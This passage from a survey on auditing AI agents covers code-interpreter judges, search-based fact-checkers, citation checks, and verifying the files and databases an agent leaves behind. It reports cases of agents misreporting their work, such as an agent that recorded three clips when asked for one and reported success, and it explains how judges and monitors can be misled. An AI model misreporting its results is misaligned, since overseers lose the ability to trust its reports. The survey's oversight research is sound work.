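These gains partly reflect the poor performance of the original judges, which all chose the correct solution less often than they would have by guessing. The wrong solutions came from GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured its style. Reversing every choice of the GPT-3.5 baseline would have given a score of 69%, almost as high as the version with tools, which scored about 21 points better than guessing. Still, running a program removes one source of bias, because the output doesn't depend on how the code looks.

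The results on maths were mixed. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the tools improved some judges, but agreement with the right answers stayed around 56%. ArenaHard, which had no tools, did better than any version with them. Its judge writes its own answer before comparing the two responses, which may help more than a calculator does. The hard part of a word problem is often setting it up, and an interpreter will run a wrong set-up without correcting it. On RewardMATH, a second set of maths problems, the version with tools beat ArenaHard.

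The tools lowered accuracy on easy code by up to 9 points. Judges built on GPT-4-class models already chose correctly more than 97% of the time, so the tools could raise accuracy by at most 3 points but could lower it by much more. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the process of running code added noise.

On general chat and safety tasks, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, largely because the system used the original judge in 73.9% of cases. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 wrong verdicts. In 9, the system had chosen the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better response was the one that refused an unsafe request. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

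### Separating the code from the careful procedure

Judges that use an interpreter often also follow a more careful procedure, which may account for much of the improvement. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *AgentV-RL*. Their judge checks a solution to a maths problem once forwards, from the given facts to the answer, and once backwards, from the answer to the facts. In each direction it plans a list of checks, works through them with up to three calls to Python, then gives a verdict.

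In one example, a solution gave the number of ways to choose 3 numbers from 34 as 5,884. An ordinary judge repeated the figure and accepted the solution. The new judge calculated the number in Python, got 5,984 and rejected the solution.

To test the judges, Zhang and colleagues had another model write 128 solutions to each problem. Each judge picked the one it trusted most. The table gives the percentage of problems for which that solution was correct:

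| Judge | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| New judge without Python | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| New judge with Python | 79.0 | 57.4 |

On MATH500, the new judge gained 5 points without Python and only another 1.6 with it, which is eight problems out of 500. When the judges chose from 64 solutions instead of 128, Python added just 0.2 points. Python helped more on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam problems. VerifiAgent scored 10 points lower on a similar maths test without its tools, so the benefit varies between systems.

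The full procedure also used 8,349 tokens per solution, compared with the original model's 2,560, and took 323 seconds instead of 119. About one in ten calls to Python ended in an error.

### Judging code without running it

Many judges read submitted code without running it, so they can accept code that doesn't run. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a damaged model wrote answers to 421 programming problems. About two-thirds of the answers were not valid Python, many because of an extra closing bracket. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, accepted 60.56% of the invalid answers.

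Python's parser catches such errors almost instantly, without running the program or needing tests. Fetanat recommends reporting the parser's result next to every judge's score. But code that parses can still be wrong. The judge accepted at least one of the damaged model's 128 answers on 96.4% of problems. Counting only accepted answers that parsed lowered this to 66.5%, and at least one answer passed the tests on only 28.3% of problems.

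Qwen-2.5-72B dates from 2024, and better models can judge code far more accurately by reading it. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 two patches, or changes to a program, for the same bug and asked whether both would give the same test results. The model could read the whole project and its tests but couldn't run them. It could run small separate scripts to check how Python behaves.

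With an ordinary prompt, Opus correctly judged whether two patches were equivalent in 78.2% of 170 deliberately difficult pairs. Ugare and Chandra then gave it a template that required it to state what each patch changed, trace every test under both patches and cite evidence for its conclusion. Accuracy rose to 88.8%, but the average number of steps increased from 10 to 28. Most of the improvement was in recognising equivalent patches. The model still missed about one in six pairs that behaved differently, usually because it hadn't followed every path through the code.

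On 200 ordinary patches written by an agent, the template raised accuracy from 87% to 93%. This is useful when setting up a large project would be slow or expensive. But the judge had both the tests and a known correct patch for comparison, and an auditor often has neither. Accuracy was measured against the actual test results, so an auditor who can run the right tests has no reason to predict them.

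Newer judges may have the opposite problem from Fetanat's and reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a benchmark by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed chip designs written in Verilog. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Simulations had confirmed which designs were faulty, so an auditor with a simulator could have identified the false alarms.

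A program can also check a judge's reasoning about code without running the code. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) translates a model's claims about a program into a formal language and tests them with a separate tool. The tool confirmed the model's reasoning in 13 of 20 cases where a program might read a variable before setting it. The other seven still needed another check, because the model could have been right about them too.

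### Tools and current models

The models in the experiments by Xu, Findeis and their colleagues are now old, and newer ones write much better code. The nearest recent measurement comes from *AgentHorizon*, which compared judges that received a whole computer-use run in one prompt with judges that inspected it using coding tools. The figures are balanced accuracy on its harder set:

| Judge | Whole run in one prompt | Coding tools |
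|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 70.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 46.8 |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 a great deal and hurt all three open-weight models in the table, much as the interpreter helped Gemini and hurt Qwen in the older experiment. But these results don't isolate the effect of an interpreter, because the judges used the tools largely to find and open screenshots, and some of the judges without tools received several screenshots merged into one image. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a leading model from late 2026 answering the same logical questions with and without an interpreter.

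Researchers already give models this access. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), the judge is Claude Opus 5 with a command line and a small program for extracting parts of very long logs, but no internet access. The limit is normally 90 minutes per task, and three and a half hours for some tasks because the judge needs time to rerun the agent's experiments.

### How correct output can mislead

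An interpreter can run code correctly and still lead the judge to a wrong verdict, for example when the test is bad. Fetanat found that the problems in MBPP, a widely used programming benchmark, don't tell the model what to name its function, but the tests call the function by a particular name. A correct function with another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names to an undamaged model, the share of problems with at least one passing answer in 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The same flaw partly explains the low pass rate for the damaged model's code.

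A judge that writes its own tests can make similar mistakes by testing for things the task doesn't require. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites a 2024 study by Tong and Zhang in which a model judging code demanded unnecessary error handling. For the charting function, a test with a text column is fair if the task allows such tables, but a test with an empty table might fail a function that does everything the user asked.

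The judge's software can also differ from the agent's. Ugare and Chandra examined a patch for the web framework Django that shortens a year to two digits with the expression `format(year, "04d")[-2:]`. In ordinary Python, this turns the year 476 into "76", as intended. But the file it changes has its own `format` function, which expects a date, so the patched code crashes. A judge that pasted the line into a fresh interpreter would see "76" and wrongly approve the patch. Opus found the problem by searching the project for the definition of `format`.

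The opposite mistake is to blame the agent for a crash in the judge's environment. Working code can fail if a library is missing or is a different version. The judge's own code can fail too, as it did in a tenth of the calls in the *AgentV-RL* experiment. Such a crash leaves the question unanswered and shouldn't count as a "no".

Finally, the output may answer a different question from the one the auditor asked. In the letter-writing example, a judge that checked only the number of Os would have favoured B, which had 60 to A's 58, although B broke the rule about capitals. A program can also end without an error because it stopped before reaching its tests, so Fetanat counted a pass only if the program printed a success message after the last test.

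In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) give two conditions that help to catch such checks. The evidence must be independent of the answer under review, and it must differ between a right answer and a wrong one. They tested a system that compares two programs by splitting the judgement into small claims and checking each one, without running the code. In 76.6% of comparisons, the system used the same questions for both programs, so the answers couldn't distinguish them. It picked the correct program only 20.7% of the time, mostly because it declared ties. The same model was right 73.4% of the time when asked directly.

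An auditor can apply the second condition to code by running a check on an answer known to be wrong, because a check that gives the same output for right and wrong answers is worthless. For the three towns, the judge could set the reported mean to 1 and confirm that the program prints `False`.

### When to call the interpreter

A judge can use these steps to decide:

1. If the question needs a fact that the trace doesn't contain, find the fact first. Use code only for any calculation that remains.
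2. Call the interpreter if answering requires a long count, a calculation, a comparison of long lists or a prediction of what a program will do. If a few lines of the trace settle the question, or if it concerns tone, intent or the quality of an explanation, read instead.
3. Before running the code, write down which output would mean "yes" and which would mean "no". If neither is clear, rewrite the question or don't use code.
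4. Take the data directly from the trace, use the agent's software versions when testing its code, and try the check on an answer that should fail.
5. If the code crashes for a reason that may not be the agent's fault, fix it or answer "unknown".

When a question comes up in thousands of runs, the judge should reuse one program that a person has reviewed. If it writes a new program for each run, each one may contain a new mistake.

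## Answering factual questions with outside sources

A judge has to consult a source outside the trace to find out how many people live in town B. Researchers have been building automatic fact-checkers that do this since at least 2023, mostly for long answers written by language models. An auditor can check an agent's report the same way.

### From a report to separate verdicts

Suppose the towns agent had ended its report with "Town B has 38,500 inhabitants. It is the smallest of the three." A fact-checker would work through these sentences in five steps:

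1. Split the text into single claims. The two claims here deserve different verdicts, because the figure is wrong but B really is the smallest town.
2. Make each claim understandable on its own. A search for "It is the smallest of the three" is useless, so the checker rewrites it as "Town B has fewer inhabitants than town A and town C."
3. Search for evidence. "Town B population census" is a better query than one containing "38,500", which would favour pages that repeat the agent's figure.
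4. Weigh the sources. A national statistics office counts for more than a travel site that doesn't explain where its number came from.
5. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unknown.

Of the steps in checking a fact, software is worst at weighing the sources. The fact-checking tool that Findeis and colleagues built leaves this entirely to the language model, with no separate check of the web pages. For human readers, Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, recommends "lateral reading", which means finding out what others write about a source instead of trusting its "about" page. He also recommends looking for other sources that confirm or dispute a claim, and tracing the claim to its origin. Tracing matters for town B because five websites that copied 38,500 from one page count as only one source.

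The last step needs three possible results. Many fact-checkers have only two, "supported" and "unsupported". Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a true claim then gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. An auditor who reads "unsupported" as "no" will wrongly fault agents for such true claims.

### SAFE and its accuracy

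The best-known automatic version of this procedure is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one to stand alone, and drops any irrelevant to the user's request. For each remaining claim, it writes up to five search queries, then judges whether the results support the claim. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls to models and search engines for a single claim.

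According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If SAFE were right whenever it agreed with the raters, its accuracy would be about 93% (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76). The true figure is probably lower, because SAFE and the raters could agree on a mistake. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to the paper's use of "superhuman", suggesting it might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

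A later test used more careful human labels. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people with full internet access check each of 786 claims from biographies, and took the majority verdict as correct. SAFE's verdicts matched the majority on 84.5% of the claims. FActScore, an older method that checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, matched on 70.0%. For example, FActScore rejected a true claim about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the fact was on the film's page and not on the page of the actor whose biography was being checked.

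Zhao and colleagues' own method reached 89.3%. It checks a Wikipedia page first and makes one Google search only if that page doesn't support the claim. Checking one answer cost about $0.07 and took 7 minutes, compared with $0.49 and 29 minutes for SAFE. They found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicates and that search snippets lacked context. This suggests that one good source is more useful to an auditor than several similar queries.

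### Newer fact-checkers

Zheng and colleagues compared SAFE with its successors on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. The older search-based systems ran on GPT-4.1. Macro-F1 averages the scores for supported and unsupported claims, and higher is better. The last column is the share of unsupported claims that each system wrongly accepted.

| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
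|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

VeriScore checks only verifiable claims, so it skips opinions. FIRE keeps searching until it can judge a claim. VeriFastScore gathers the evidence first, then uses a small trained model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass, as *ElementCheck* (2026) explains. Zheng and colleagues' own system, EAVer, is a trained model with 8 billion parameters. It groups claims about the same subject, searches only when it is unsure about a group, and reuses what it finds for related claims.

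SAFE made over a hundred searches per answer and still scored below GPT-4.1, which made no searches. The score covers only claims that the software could match to the human-labelled list, and each system splits answers differently, so this doesn't prove that searching hurts. More worryingly, even EAVer accepted over a third of the unsupported claims. A judge with that error rate could easily pass the false figure for town B.

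Other tests found the opposite weakness. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI news reporting, likewise found its judge more reliable at confirming claims than at rejecting them. Which error is more common evidently depends on the claims and on how annotators treat unsettled ones, so an auditor should measure both kinds on questions like their own.

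A verdict also depends on which sources the checker uses. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of claims counted as supported fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long biographies, and the ranking of the models changed. A "supported" verdict therefore means little unless the auditor records which sources the checker could use.

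Research agents' reports are harder to check than biographies, because one sentence may combine several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduced a checker for such reports. It reads the whole report for context, plans its searches, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions when details are missing. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* reports that the checker was 83.4% accurate, compared with 69.1% for an earlier deep-research system and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker.

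The human results may be more useful to auditors. Specialists with PhD-level training, checking claims from reports in their own fields, were right about only 60.8% of a hidden set with known answers. The researchers then had the experts review disagreements instead. Whenever the AI checker disagreed with a claim's current label, it had to submit evidence, and an expert compared its case with the case for the existing label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden set reached 90.9%. The checker's challenges helped shape the final benchmark, which could therefore favour similar checkers. But the experts' improvement is a good reason to show a human reviewer two competing arguments with their sources instead of the claim alone.

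### Two questions about one web page

For town B, whether the page gives the agent's figure is a logical question if the trace contains the page's text, and whether that figure is true is a factual one. All four combinations of answers are possible:

| Page gives | Agent reports | Official figure | Matches the page? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,500 | 38,500 | 35,800 | Yes | No |
| 35,800 | 38,500 | 35,800 | No | No |
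| 38,500 | 35,800 | 35,800 | No | Yes |
| 35,800 | 35,800 | 35,800 | Yes | Yes |

The top row describes the three-towns run. In that case, the developer should give the agent better sources. In the second row, the source was correct but the agent misread it. In the third, the agent reported a true number that its source contradicts, perhaps from memory, and it may report a false one next time.

Citation-checkers often merge the two questions. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked reports by 14 models for whether each cited link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the claim. They call the third result "factual accuracy", but the judge compares the claim only with the cited page. A report that gave 38,500 for town B and cited the false page would therefore earn full marks.

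For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The share of claims supported fell with longer research. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of these failures may come from the method. A citation at the end of a passage counts as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it wasn't meant to support. The judge also fetches each page again instead of reading the version the agent saw, so later edits can look like the agent's mistakes. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper describes, since success rates such as 93.3% and 16.7% fit 30 queries per model.

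Other citation checks have produced quite different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which cited pages supported 78% to 94% of the claims linked to them. On another benchmark, DRACO, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These figures come from different tasks and scoring rules, so an auditor can't use them to rank agents across benchmarks.

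When several agents share the work, one may read the web and take notes while another writes the report from those notes. The auditor then has to compare the page with the notes and the notes with the report to find out which agent made a mistake. If the page gives 35,800 for town B but the notes and the report give 38,500, the note-taker made the mistake and the writer copied the notes correctly. The annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compare each sentence of a report with the plan, the researchers' notes and the list of verified web addresses.

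*DailyReport* (2026) separately scores whether each claim is true and whether it is consistent with the cited pages. But the cited pages are also among the sources used to decide whether a claim is true. For town B, the false page would then serve as evidence for its own figure. The checker should have to use at least one source that is independent of the agent's. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the entire chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

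### When checking means redoing the task

Answering a question sometimes requires looking up more than one fact. In the pie-menu task from Bhonsle and colleagues, where Auto-Eval Judge relied on the log and passed a wrong answer, the agent had to find out which author of the 2015 study had published before, then name that author's first paper.

A judge can confirm with one search that a researcher wrote a particular paper. To confirm that it was their *first*, the judge needs a complete, dated list of their publications that excludes papers by other people with the same name. It must also work out which of the 2015 authors had published before, so checking the answer requires doing the whole task.

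An answer that names someone's first paper can be much easier to refute than to confirm, because a single earlier paper by the same person refutes it. The same applies to answers that contain "cheapest", "only" or "all". A judge with little time can therefore look for a counterexample and answer "no" if it finds one. If it finds none, the right answer is usually "unknown", unless the search was thorough.

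Bhonsle and colleagues currently forbid their judge to solve tasks, to keep its role distinct from the agent's. After the pie-menu error, they concluded that a judge has to perform the task itself to validate answers properly. The main argument for this is that the judge then doesn't start from the agent's log, so a false page in the log can't mislead it unless it finds the same page again. Writing an answer first may also make a judge harder to sway. In Findeis and colleagues' tests on long factual answers, a simple GPT-4o judge scored 63% without a fact-checking tool and 81% with one. A judge with a longer prompt, which included an instruction to write its own answer, scored 78% without the tool and 80% with it.

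The obvious objection to having the judge find the answer itself is that it may have to do as much work as the agent did. A second is that the judge may be no better at the task. Suppose that over 100 runs the agent and the judge each find the right answer 60% of the time, independently of each other. Both are right in 36 runs, only the agent is right in 24, only the judge in 24, and both are wrong in 16. A judge that passes only answers matching its own would reject 24 of the agent's 60 correct answers.

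The 16 runs in which the judge and the agent are both wrong matter most. If their wrong answers always differ, the judge rejects all 16. If they always match, it passes all 16, and 31% of its 52 passes are mistakes. Matching errors are likely when the two rely on the same search engine or, as in the Auto-Eval Judge experiments, on the same system.

Redoing the task is probably worth the effort when the answer depends on a complete search and a mistake would have serious consequences. The judge should work out its own answer before it sees the agent's, preferably with a different model and different sources. If the answers differ, the judge should compare the evidence for each, because its own answer may be the wrong one.

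### Judging an answer from the trace alone

Auditors can instead infer from the agent's research whether its answer is likely to be right, which takes fewer resources. Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SearchAtlas* on 1,350 runs by five search agents, about 573 of which ended with a correct answer. As a baseline, they gave GPT-5.2 the question, the agent's answer and the full trace. They told it not to use its own knowledge or solve the question, and to treat every fact as unknown unless the trace supported it.

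Their own method, SearchAtlas, turns the trace into a graph that links each search to the earlier results that prompted it, and to the parts of the answer it supports. A run gets a higher score when the evidence leads to the answer in a pattern that suits the question, and when the searches behind the answer cover the question's conditions. Unverified facts from the agent's memory lower the score. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the precision and recall in the paper:

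| | GPT-5.2 reading the trace | SearchAtlas score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Right answers accepted | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 93% | 80% |

Rejecting every answer would have been correct in 58% of runs, so the trace clearly contains useful evidence. But GPT-5.2 rejected more than half of the right answers. Its instructions made it choose between "correct" and "incorrect" even when the evidence was incomplete, so it might have answered "unknown" in some of those cases if it had that option.

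SearchAtlas predicted more outcomes correctly, but it accepted about 159 wrong answers, three times GPT-5.2's 53. An auditor who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers might prefer GPT-5.2. The comparison also favours SearchAtlas, because Sang and colleagues used questions with known answers to tune its cut-off for each agent and benchmark, but did no such tuning for GPT-5.2.

A well-organised search can still end at the wrong answer. Sang and colleagues examined 100 runs in which the score and the outcome disagreed, and 68 of them were wrong answers with high scores. In one, an agent decided early on that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic, and it kept collecting evidence about them even though some of it contradicted the question. A careful reader could catch that error from the trace, but not the false figure for town B, because nothing in the trace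 contradicts it.

The trace is therefore better for finding suspicious answers than for confirming correct ones. Neither method could search the web, so the experiment doesn't show how much outside sources would have helped.

### Dates and conflicting sources

The answers to some factual questions change over time, so those questions need a date. Suppose the agent reports the latest official population of town B on 1 March, the statistics office publishes a new figure on 10 March, and the audit takes place on 20 March. The agent was right, but a judge that searches on the day of the audit will conclude that it was wrong. "Did the agent report the most recent figure?" should become "Did the agent report the latest official figure published by 1 March?"

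To answer the dated question, the judge needs a snapshot, a copy of the source as it stood at the time. The simplest way to get one is for the agent's software to save each page it opens, with the date. That copy shows only what the agent saw, so the auditor should also save the official source used in the check. If no copy from the right date exists, the judge may have to answer "unknown".

One fact can also have two dates. Zheng and colleagues use the example of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He won the 1921 prize but was presented with it in 1922, so a search returns pages with both years and a checker can easily pick the wrong one. In their test, EAVer was less accurate on medium-confidence claims (67.3%) than on low-confidence ones (80.4%). They suggest this is because obscure names lead to more precise searches than half-familiar claims do.

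When sources disagree, the judge should first check that they describe the same thing. A page that gives a population of 38,500 and a census that gives 35,800 could both be right if the page covers an earlier year or includes the surrounding villages. The verification question should then specify the year and the boundary. If reputable sources still disagree about the same quantity, answering "yes" based on one of them hides the conflict. The human raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) could label a sentence "disputed" as well as "accurate", "inaccurate" or "unsupported". An auditor who needs a yes or no can follow Liu and colleagues' advice to decide in advance which source takes precedence.

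### The judge's memory as a source

When a judge answers from memory, no one can inspect its source or easily tell how old it is. You and colleagues give the example of checking whether a drug dosage matches current prescribing information. A model may repeat guidance that has since changed, and nothing in its answer will show this. They also warn that a judge relying on its existing knowledge may penalise a valid approach because it is new.

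Judges that rely on memory tend to be too lenient. In the test on FaStFact-Bench, without search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of the unsupported claims and GPT-4.1 accepted 61%. On the study's other dataset, they accepted 69% and 74%. A false claim in a fluent report usually sounds plausible, and a model that can't look it up has little reason to reject it.

Searching for every claim can make a judge's verdicts worse. When Zheng and colleagues removed the step that lets EAVer skip the search for claims it is confident about, searches per answer rose from 4.1 to 7.7 and Macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 72.2. But in a separate test, about 15% of EAVer's high-confidence verdicts were wrong. A reasonable rule is to let the judge rely on memory for facts that don't change, such as the year of a battle, and to require a search for facts that do, such as populations, prices and office-holders, however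 confident the judge is.

### How people check the evidence

When automatic checks leave a question at "unknown", a person has to look at the sources. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) measured how much of a trace that person needs by marking the steps necessary to verify each answer in 96 runs by web agents. The average run had 12.3 steps and 5.2 page visits, but only 3.1 steps and 2.2 pages were needed for verification. The rest were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and navigation.

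Their tool, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out those evidence pages. It opens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms, filters and scroll position restored and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. HANSEL opens the results page as the agent left it, whereas an ordinary link might open the site's front page. The user can then spot that the agent searched the wrong location, correct it on the page and read off the right answer. Redoing the part that went wrong therefore takes much less effort.

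HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and 80.2% of the pages it showed were among those marked. In a study with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort they needed on tasks they completed correctly, but this isn't evidence that they made fewer mistakes.

The tool also shows only pages the agent visited. For town B, it would highlight 38,500 on the false page, and a hurried user could take the highlight as confirmation. Live pages can change after the run, so a price or population may differ from what the agent saw. An auditor who uses such a tool for factual questions should put a saved copy of the agent's page next to an independent source, such as the census entry for town B.

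## Questions about the state the agent left behind

Suppose the towns agent saves its table by calling a tool that writes a file, and the tool returns "success". The file could still be missing or wrong, because a later clean-up command might have deleted its folder or another program might have overwritten it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in office software, a run can look successful on screen while the agent's edits remain unsaved.

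Whether the file holds the three rows is a state question. The trace doesn't settle it, and no website or reference book covers one folder on one machine. The evidence is also less durable than a census, since it may vanish when someone shuts the machine down. A state question therefore needs a time as well as a place:

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent call the tool that saves the file? | The trace |
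| Did the file hold the three rows when the run ended? | The file at that moment, or a copy made then |
| Does the file hold them now? | The file today |
| Are the three figures true? | An official source |

### Reading the state with a program

The most direct check is a program that opens the file, counts the rows and compares the numbers with those in the trace. It works like code run on the trace, except that it also reads input from the agent's environment.

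*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents such programs for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Because applications store their state in different places, the programs read it in different ways, including through a browser's debugging interface, LibreOffice's scripting interface, settings databases and saved files.

Human annotators then judged 120 finished runs. The programs matched the human verdict on 113 of them, and a model judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the programs agreed with the annotators 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%. The model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the relevant steps and looked at their screenshots. In one task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looks almost right in a screenshot,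 but a program that reads the workbook finds the mistake immediately.

The programs read the application's state while the judge saw only pictures of it, so this result reflects the difference in evidence more than an advantage of code over models. The choice of tasks also favoured the programs, because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that no program could fully check, such as one that depends on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes.

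A program is also reliable only if its author knows where the application keeps its data. One of these programs looked for photo tags in the wrong database of the photo editor darktable. The query failed, and the program counted this as a "no" and rejected four criteria that the agent had met. To find such errors, Wei and colleagues ran 450 easy tasks and compared each program with a model judge. The two disagreed in 159 runs, and the program was wrong in 76 of them. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76. On the 120 human-labelled runs, the repairs raised the programs' agreement with the labels from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the programs were only about six points better than the model judge. A failed query should count as "unknown", like a crash in the judge's own code.

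Checking only the final state can credit an agent with work it didn't do. If a correct towns file was already in the folder from an earlier run, an agent that did nothing would pass. The checking programs in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) therefore examine the platform before and after the run. *Agent World Model* (2026) gives a model judge the trace and the results of code that compares the database before and after the run.

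The checking software can also change the answer. OpenComputer tries to save the open document before it runs some of its checks. This is reasonable for scoring whether the agent made the right edits, but an auditor who asks whether the agent *saved* its work could get a "yes" for a document the agent left unsaved.

### Replaying the actions in a fresh copy

If the original environment no longer exists, an auditor can start a fresh copy, carry out the recorded actions in order and inspect the result. The agent's model must not choose the actions again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that when an agent calls its tools again in a live rerun, the results can differ because of the agent's behaviour as well as the tools' responses.

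*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets four conditions for a guaranteed replay:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same.
- The software always behaves the same way when given the same state and inputs.
- The record includes every outside result that affected the state, such as tool outputs and the order of events.
- The replay returns a recorded result only for the matching request.

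These conditions are easy to break. If the towns agent failed to save its table because the disk was full, a replay on an empty disk would produce a complete file that never existed in the original run. If the agent ran a script that downloaded the figures and saved them, the replay would save whatever the website returns at the time of the replay.

Returning the recorded web page instead of fetching a new one solves the second problem, but recorded results can't replace every tool call. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that can re-run a command while taking model responses and some tool results from the record. If the agent saved its file through one of those tools, the replay would return "success" without writing the file. The auditor needs to use recorded results for the searches but actually run the save. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) built a system that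 combines the two this way, although they use it to test changes to an agent's code.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how often replay works. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of a 2024 GPT-4o agent in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. They replayed each run twice with the settings they had reconstructed, and twice more while also resetting the random-number generator before every step. The table counts the runs that matched the original both times:

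| What had to match | Reconstructed settings | With random numbers reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and benchmark verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One long run never finished replaying, so its final state remains unknown.

Most of the mismatches were harmless. With the reconstructed settings, 25 replays first differed from the original in text about when a login token (a temporary digital pass) expires. Of these, 24 still made the same database changes and received the same verdict, and the other was the unfinished run. Four other replays had the right output and verdict but left different rows in the phone app's database, including password-reset codes. A matching verdict therefore doesn't prove that the replay restored every row an auditor might ask about.

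Two replays can leave matching databases and still behave differently afterward. In one run, both kinds of replay passed every check, but one had used 20 different login tokens and the other had received the same token each time. When Liu and Lu logged out and tried the earliest token again, it still worked in the first replay but failed in the second. Logging out cancels only the current token, which in the second replay was also the earliest one.

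The benchmark's own checker also caused the software that exports database changes to read from the wrong database in 10 of the runs, although the original rows were intact. An auditor should therefore copy the state before running any checker. All of these figures come from one old version of a simulated environment, and replays involving live websites would probably fail more often.

### Letting a judge explore

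Somebody has to write a checking program for each application, whereas a judge with tools can look for the evidence itself. Sun and colleagues built a judge that first finds which applications, folders and databases exist, then lists the task's requirements and chooses how to check each one, for example by taking a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database.

The judge never accepts the agent's own report as proof. When it has access to the machine, it marks a requirement as met only after reading something that persists, such as a file or database row, and as unmet only after two separate checks contradict the requirement. If it can't mark a requirement either way and no other requirement has failed, it abstains.

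Sun and colleagues tested the judge on Android tasks, counting abstentions as "fail". When the judge could only see the screen, it decided 45% of runs and was right in 77.0% of all runs. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82% and was right in 90.5%. These rates fit 74 runs, 33 of them successful. On those numbers, the judge recognised 19 successes from the screen alone and 29 with the extra access, and wrongly passed three failed runs in both cases.

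In one run, the user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. The judge found all three in the phone's media store. A simpler judge that saw only the final screenshot passed the run, and so did a checking program that a model had written for the task.

A judge that explores can also disturb what it is checking. Sun and colleagues save a snapshot of the whole device when the run ends. They restrict the judge to a fixed list of commands for reading data and compare the relevant stored data before and after each check. The command that reads the clipboard runs last because it disturbs the screen. The judge used about 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for the model-written program.

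### What tools add in AJ-Bench

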